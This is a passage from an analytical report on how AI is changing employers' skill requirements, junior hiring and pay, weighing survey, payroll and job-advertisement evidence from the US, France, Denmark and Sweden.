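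The share of employers selecting analytical thinking apparently fell from about 70% to 45% by 2027. A quarter of the world's large employers are unlikely to have stopped needing analysis in two years, and the 2027 category also includes systems thinking, which should have raised the figure if it had any effect. A change in the question or in the number of skills that employers tended to select is a likelier cause. Such a change would also lower the shares for other skills, so it could account for the proportionally smaller fall in programming, from 17% to 13%.

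The order of the skills is a safer guide than the percentages. Among the non-technical skills, resilience and analytical thinking have swapped first and second place, with one point between them, and leadership has dropped from third to joint fourth. The clearest change is that two AI skills now rank above all the non-technical ones. Employers expect 40% of workers' core skills to change within five years, about the same as the 39% in the earlier edition.

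### Why communication can rank first while AI skills grow fastest

A skill can gain importance quickly and still rank below others. Suppose that by 2032 the share of US employers who call communication very important rises from 83% to 85%, while the share for AI tools doubles from 30% to 60%. AI tools would have gained 30 points and communication only 2, but AI tools would still rank lower. Communication also has little room to rise on this scale, at most 17 points compared with 70 for AI tools.

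For its *2026 Corporate Recruiters Survey Report* (2026), the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which runs the GMAT entrance exam for business schools, surveyed more than 620 recruiters and hiring managers between January and May. Skills in technology, AI and data analysis gained the most importance compared with the year before, but communication and adaptability ranked highest.

This doesn't fully reconcile the two December surveys, because the Forum's employers also put AI literacy first today. Part of the difference must come from which workers the managers had in mind. Gallup asked about people starting their first jobs, whom an employer can train, while the Forum asked about the whole workforce, including the specialists who build and run AI systems. A company with 16,000 employees can reasonably call AI a core skill even if it expects little AI skill from a new receptionist.

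The results also depend on how each survey lists skills. Gallup offered communication as a single item. The Forum's top ten splits social skills into leadership, teamwork and customer service, so an employer who mainly wants people who deal well with others has to divide that preference or tick all three. The top ten also has two AI entries, which many employers probably tick together. In Gallup's poll, an employer could call every skill very important, which favours skills no employer would want to be without.

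### What firms that use AI report

The OECD has asked employers more directly what AI changed. Its first surveys, in early 2022, covered over 2,000 employers and 5,000 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) analyses the results. The OECD concludes from employers' answers that AI increases the need for high-skilled workers.

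These managers at least know their own firms, and they were describing a change that had already happened. They still had to guess what their firm would have needed without AI, at a time when many employers were hiring more graduates anyway. The question also went only to firms that had adopted AI. The OECD reports that lack of skills was the second most common barrier to adoption, after cost, so firms that couldn't find educated workers were less likely to be included.

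The interviewers asked whether a lack of skills had *ever* been a barrier. A firm that solved the problem years ago would still say yes, so the answers can't measure a current shortage.

The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, in 13 countries and more industries than before. But it updated the questionnaires, Canada and France are no longer included, and Belgium and Poland took part only in the survey of workers. Only Austria, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the United States have employer data from both years. A fair comparison would have to use only finance and manufacturing data from those five countries, and only questions whose wording stayed the same.

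Even that comparison could mislead, because the group of firms using AI has grown. If 60 of 100 adopters in 2022 said AI had raised their need for graduates, and 90 of 300 more firms that later adopted simple chatbots said the same, the share would fall from 60% to 37.5% even though no firm had changed its answer. Following the original adopters separately would avoid this.

### How much the answers are worth

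Managers can call communication very important without giving anything up, but choosing between two applicants, or paying one of them more, involves a trade-off. The evidence from pay gives weaker support for the importance of human skills. In the American advertisements for AI roles, for example, teamwork carried no clear wage premium. Nearly half of employers in Gallup's poll said critical thinking is hard to find, compared with 38% for AI tools, but the shortage is mild if employers won't pay more to end it.

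The high rating for communication would also have to be new, or at least rising, to count as an effect of AI. Gallup and Lumina call these skills ones that employers "have historically valued". Security Management's *Despite Training and Skill Gaps, U.S. Employers Still Prefer College Graduates* reports that an earlier 2026 poll by the two organisations, of 2,000 employers, dealt with degrees and training. A single rating of 83% can't show a trend. GMAC's annual survey is better suited to showing one, but it covers only people who recruit business graduates.

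AI could plausibly make communication more valuable. Steve Pemberton of Seramount, a human resources advisory firm, told Lin that AI can draft a customer update in seconds, but someone still has to notice that it promises a delivery date nobody has confirmed. His example describes the work well but doesn't show how many people it requires. In the hypothetical firm of four analysts, talking with clients mattered just as much to those who remained, and their manager would rate it as highly as before. The answers from GMAC's recruiters fit this case, since one in three said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI, and communication still topped the recruiters' list.

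Unlike ratings, expectations can be checked later. In the 2025 edition, employers expected 39% of core skills to change by 2030. At a steady pace, about 16% should have changed after two years, and the Forum could ask the same companies whether that happened. The 82% for AI literacy will be harder to check against job advertisements, since employers may stop mentioning the skill once everyone has it. Asking the same employers the same question in 2032 would be a better test if the Forum keeps its categories fixed, which it doesn't seem to have done between the last two editions.

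What companies and workers already spend time and money on is better evidence than their predictions. Coursera, an online course provider, found that AI literacy's share of learning hours on its platform had grown by as much as 17-fold since 2023, though presumably from a very low base. But by the Forum's count, 64 of every 100 workers will need training by 2032, and employers expect 14 of those 64 to go without it, up from 11 in the previous edition of its report.

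## Jobs and pay where skill requirements changed

A skill profile can't show whether AI is complementing workers or replacing them, because the four-analyst firm would have the same profile whether it grew to five people or shrank to two and a half. The number of jobs and their pay can show which is happening. Economists have measured both since ChatGPT's release and have found, fairly consistently, that AI has had little visible effect on total employment or pay, but that employers in exposed occupations are hiring fewer young people. This decline also affects the skill studies, because it changes which jobs employers advertise.

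### Freelance work after ChatGPT

AI's effects should appear early on freelance platforms because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. A shop owner who needs a leaflet translated can skip posting the job if a chatbot's translation is good enough.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, studied postings on a leading platform of this kind. They used topic-sorting software to divide the postings into 116 narrow skill clusters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each cluster as substitutable, complementary or unaffected by language models. Such labels alone are another kind of exposure score. But the study also counts the postings, and because each one is a commission for paid work, the counts are stronger evidence than the wording of an advertisement.

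After ChatGPT's launch, demand on the platform rose only in the complementary and unaffected clusters. In substitutable clusters such as writing and translation, it fell 20–50% below the trend the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

Among the complementary clusters, demand for machine learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, presumably from a low base. Demand for novices fell even in these clusters, so only experienced freelancers seem to have gained. Whether a skill complements AI can therefore depend on how much of it a person has, which is closer to O\*NET's level rating than to its importance rating.

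GPT-4o's labels may not be fully independent of the results they are supposed to predict. The model was trained partly on text written after ChatGPT's launch, possibly including articles about translators who had lost work.

Clients buy freelance work in small, self-contained pieces, which are the easiest to hand to a chatbot, so the falls are probably larger than those among employees. Some of the lost work may also have moved in-house. If a marketing assistant now writes a leaflet with ChatGPT, the freelance platform loses a posting, but the assistant's employer may value writing as much as before. The study is good evidence that AI replaced writing bought from freelancers, but weaker evidence about how many people with writing skills firms want to employ.

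### Simple tasks and expert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why losing tasks to a machine can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. A job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. When a technology takes over some of these tasks, the expertise needed for the rest rises or falls, depending on which tasks were taken over, and that changes who can do the job. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) describes the model as one in which expert workers can compete for less expert work, but less expert workers can't compete for expert work. When the required expertise rises, fewer people can do the job, so pay rises and employment falls, and the opposite happens when it falls.

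Take an invented accounts clerk who spends 30 hours a week entering invoices, which needs a level of 2 on O\*NET's seven-point scale, and 10 hours settling disputed bills with suppliers, which needs a level of 5. Weighted by hours, the job's average level is

$$\frac{30 \times 2 + 10 \times 5}{40} = 2.75 .$$

If AI enters the invoices, only the disputes remain and the average rises to 5. Clerks hired for fast, accurate typing no longer qualify. One clerk can now handle the disputes that four used to share, so the firm needs a quarter as many clerks unless its business grows. It also has to pay more for clerks who are good at disputes. In the skill profile, data entry becomes less important, while negotiation and problem solving become more important and are needed at a higher level.

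Satellite navigation, an older technology, had the opposite effect on taxi driving. Before it, a driver in a large city had to learn the streets by heart, which could take years. With a navigation app, almost anyone with a licence can do the job, so more people drive taxis and each earns less. Knowledge of geography therefore matters less in the job's skill profile. Driving and dealing with passengers need no more skill than before, but they make up a larger share of what the job requires.

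Social skills therefore become more important in both profiles, although pay rises in one occupation and falls in the other. Counting how often employers mention social skills wouldn't distinguish the clerk from the driver, but the level rating would, because the average level rises for the clerk and falls for the driver. This makes the weakest result in Cantarella and colleagues' study of O\*NET more interesting. They found almost no change when they looked at level alone, though most of those ratings date from before ChatGPT.

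Freund and Mann write that Autor and Thompson used the argument to explain why automating routine work often raised pay in the occupations that did most of it, even as those occupations lost jobs. It isn't yet clear which case applies to generative AI, because language models can do both simple tasks, such as filing a paralegal's documents, and expert ones, such as drafting a contract.

### Two projections of what AI does to pay

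Freund and Mann apply a similar idea to individual workers. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who is exceptionally good at it loses, while a colleague with the same job title who is better with clients gains. In their projection for language models, office workers who specialise in processing information leave their occupations and take large pay cuts. Those who are good at customer-facing and coordination tasks stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who move into office jobs they had avoided because of the information processing.

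Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, are less optimistic about verbal skills. They project that these skills will lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills will keep much of theirs. The occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as in the taxi example.

The two projections differ mainly in what they assume about the work that AI leaves to people. Freund and Mann assume that AI takes over some tasks and leaves the rest as hard as before. Althoff and Reichardt assume that AI also lowers the skill people need for the tasks they keep, an effect they call simplification. If a tool tells a junior adviser what to say to an angry client, the ability to handle angry clients stops being rare. Whether AI raises the pay of good communicators depends a good deal on which assumption is more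 accurate. Experiments in which weaker workers gained most from AI give some support to simplification.

Both results are projections, not observed outcomes, based on the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, and they are sensitive to assumptions. In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%. When they account for less skilled workers' slower adoption of AI, the rise shrinks to 0.3%.

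### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. The paper tracks a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of the extent to which language models could do each occupation's O\*NET tasks.

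Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

below where they would be if their numbers had kept pace with those of their peers. About half of the gap is growth elsewhere, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily.

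There was no comparable fall in employment among older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of job losses across the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall in their employment can have little effect on the total.

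The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. These data add to the IMF's regional estimate of fewer jobs in vulnerable occupations, which didn't separate young workers from older ones.

Pay changed much less than employment. Average pay can rise just because a firm stops hiring beginners, so the researchers looked separately at employees who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear link to exposure. The records cover only base salary, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or share awards, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

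Fewer jobs at roughly the same pay is closer to the accounts clerk's case than the taxi driver's, except that the clerk's pay rose. AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay that cancel out. Pay may also be slow to adjust. Employers seldom cut starting salaries, and scarcity or competition may take several years to affect them.

### Automating and assisting uses

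Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether changes in employment differed with how people use AI. They used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as either assisting people (which Anthropic calls augmentation) or automating tasks. For each occupation, they calculated the share of related use that was of each kind, then examined how these shares and total use were related to the change in employment.

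Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 for each additional standard deviation of automating use. It was 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero at older ages. Assisting use had no clear link to young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among people aged 41 to 49. So where AI seems to help people instead of taking over their tasks, experienced workers have gained so far.

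This is better evidence on complementarity than a skill list, because the outcome is the number of jobs. The labels are still questionable. The fifth of occupations with the lowest scores for assisting use average about 0.01% of Claude conversations each, against 0.3–0.5% in the top three fifths. Comparing high and low scores therefore partly means comparing occupations that use AI with occupations that hardly use it. With newer Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, the result for automating use held up, but the pattern for assisting use became mixed.

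People may also hand a task over to AI because it is simple and self-contained, and employers give beginners many such tasks. The automating score might then mostly measure how much of an occupation's work used to go to juniors. AI could still be responsible for the result, but the kind of task would explain it better than the style of the conversation.

In a separate comparison that comes closer to measuring skills, the researchers scored occupations on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. The codified score combines required education with subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score combines required experience and on-the-job training with activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching others. Young workers' employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and experienced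 workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. Adjusting for how many workers have degrees removes the first result but not the second. Because the tacit score mixes social skills such as conflict resolution and coaching with years of experience, the second result doesn't show whether social skills explain the faster growth.

### Objections to the payroll study

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The US central bank had begun to raise rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Others have pointed to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners, and to lost schooling during the pandemic. The table gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates, adjusted for each factor, of how many percentage points employment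 growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates and remote work, or excluding computer occupations, changes the estimate little. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity may miss the effect on office jobs, because it comes from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods. However, the gap has kept widening since rates peaked.

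Education is a much stronger objection. Adjusting for it cuts the estimate by half or more, and with all three adjustments neither column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers reply that adjusting for degrees may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. That's reasonable, but the range is wide, and the lower end is compatible with no effect. It helps their case that even among occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed.

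Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. The other 17 took them below their 2018–19 position, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole fall.

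The size of the gap is less certain outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs. Over 2022–24, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large official survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, they disagree on the gap's direction, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% figure probably describes young people in office work fairly well but overstates the gap for the whole country.

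### Hiring in France, Denmark and Sweden

French records show the same fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It also reported that fewer contracts were ending, which can make the fall in hiring hard to see in headcounts, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

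Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires up to March 2026 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Contract endings fell by 23% and 6%. The exposed occupations now make about 75,000 fewer such hires a year. Suppose a group of 1,000 young employees used to gain 300 people a year and lose 300. At the rates for the most exposed occupations, it would now gain 216 and lose 231, shrinking by 1.5% a year. Employee counts alone would therefore show only a small decline despite the large drop in hiring.

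Part of the fall in exits may follow from the fall in hiring, since people who have just started a job are the most likely to leave it. The French exposure score also factors in human contact and physical presence, so it gives social work a lower score, much as the index behind the European advertisement study does. Translators and journalists rank among the most exposed. The study can't show separately whether human contact protects jobs, because the score already includes it.

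All these studies infer AI's influence from occupations. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) instead identifies which Danish firms used AI. It links an official survey of firms' technology to monthly pay records and compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with the employment path each was already on. This accounts better for differences between adopters and other firms than Mason and colleagues' Australian comparison did. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment had fallen 6% further below its earlier path after two years and 11% by late 2025. Lower hiring explains the gap. Adopters' hiring was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others. Wages did not respond.

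Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an earlier Danish study that found effects below 1%. The newer estimate nearly doubled between two years after adoption and late 2025, so a study that ended sooner would have found a smaller effect. But the shrinking firms all have fewer than 100 full-time staff and employ too few people to noticeably change the national total. The researchers attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI.

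Economists using register data for the whole Swedish workforce up to June 2025 found that, within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. They attribute the overall drop in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. The gap therefore runs in the same direction in four countries with different labour laws and different data, but its size ranges from modest to large.

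### What employers say about cuts

Employers' reports are consistent with this evidence. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026 and based on surveys it repeated that year, finds no widespread displacement so far, but a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and employees of large firms.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that over the past year, 39% of employers that use AI increased their staff and 11% reduced it, while 12% of employers that don't use AI made reductions. Among the firms that linked cuts to AI, 47% said beginners were affected more than experienced staff. Of these firms, 38% froze hiring, 28% dismissed people, and 31% did both. Among employers that use AI, 71% expect it to have no effect on their headcount over the next year.

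The similar shares of firms making cuts, 11% and 12%, are mild evidence against large losses, though firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway. A question about reductions also misses the less visible change in the payroll data. For example, a firm of 200 that replaces five departing juniors with three seniors and two contractors might report that AI eliminated no jobs. The OECD's finding on large employers seems at odds with the Danish finding that only smaller firms shrank. Large firms might make more visible cuts while small ones stop recruiting, but neither source tests this.

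In a spring 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, which Genre and Parpais describe for the Banque de France, firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment, and no significant fall in their selling prices. If firms keep the savings instead of cutting prices, clients have less reason to buy the extra work that could save jobs in the four-analyst firm, and workers whose skills seem to complement AI, judging by the content of their work, could still lose their jobs.

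### What a fall in junior hiring does to skill counts

If employers advertise fewer junior posts, the remaining advertisements are more senior on average. Employers presumably ask more often for judgment, leadership and experience with clients in senior posts. The mix of skills advertised for an occupation can therefore shift towards these skills without any employer changing what it requires for a given post.

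Suppose that 100 advertisements for analysts are half junior and half senior, and that 40% of the junior ones and 80% of the senior ones ask for judgment. The overall share is 60%. Junior advertisements then fall by 28%, as permanent hires of young people did in France, which leaves 36 junior and 50 senior. The share is now 54.4 out of 86, or 63.3%. In symbols, if neither kind of advertisement changes its wording,

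$$\Delta r = (r_S - r_J)\,\Delta\sigma ,$$

where $r_S$ and $r_J$ are the shares of senior and junior advertisements that ask for the skill and $\sigma$ is the senior share of all advertisements. Here that is 0.40 × 0.081, or about 3.3 points. A researcher would record a within-occupation rise in demand for judgment, although the number of advertisements asking for it fell from 60 to about 54.

Average advertised pay would also rise. If the junior posts pay $25 an hour and the senior ones $45, the average goes from $35 to $36.60, an increase of nearly 5%, even though nobody's pay changes. That is more than the 3% premium IMF economists found for new skills, though they compared advertisements within narrow groups, which removes some of this effect.

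The size of the distortion depends on how much junior and senior advertisements differ, and for communication they may not differ much. Employers surveyed by Gallup rated it the most important skill in entry-level hires, and 87% of advertisements in the European data already listed a social skill. If junior and senior posts were equally common, the widest possible gap would be 100% of senior posts against 74% of junior ones, and the shift above would raise the overall share by about 2 points. Because the share would rise, a loss of junior posts can't explain why the European study found social skills declining. For AI skills the effect is close to zero, since the difference between senior and junior roles in Singapore is only one percentage point.

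Comparing each employer with its own past, as Green did, doesn't remove the problem. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés to track 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, and treated a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for people to integrate it. Junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to others, mostly through slower hiring, while senior employment hardly changed. The mix of junior and senior workers therefore shifts within adopting firms, where AI should also affect skill requirements most.

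Some of the skill studies partly control for seniority. Mäkelä and colleagues adjust for required experience when they compare AI roles with other roles. In Singapore, mentions of AI skills rose in middle and senior roles but not in junior ones, so a loss of junior posts can't explain the rise. In the Chinese study of displacement and augmentation, AI exposure was associated with lower experience requirements. Advertisements there may have shifted toward junior roles, which could explain some of the fall in demand for analytical skills.

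A direct test would compare 2022 and 2026 advertisements for, say, analysts with less than two years' experience, and do the same for analysts with more than five. Or it could weight later advertisements to match the 2022 mix of experience levels, as statisticians do when they adjust death rates for an ageing population. Either method would need a large sample, and the junior jobs still being advertised may be unusual.

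Holding seniority fixed can hide a real change in what an occupation requires, because AI may be the reason the job became more senior. When AI takes over the accounts clerk's invoices, only disputes are left, and the firm may advertise for someone with five years' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the same difficulty with degrees and gave estimates both with and without holding them fixed, which would suit the skill studies too.
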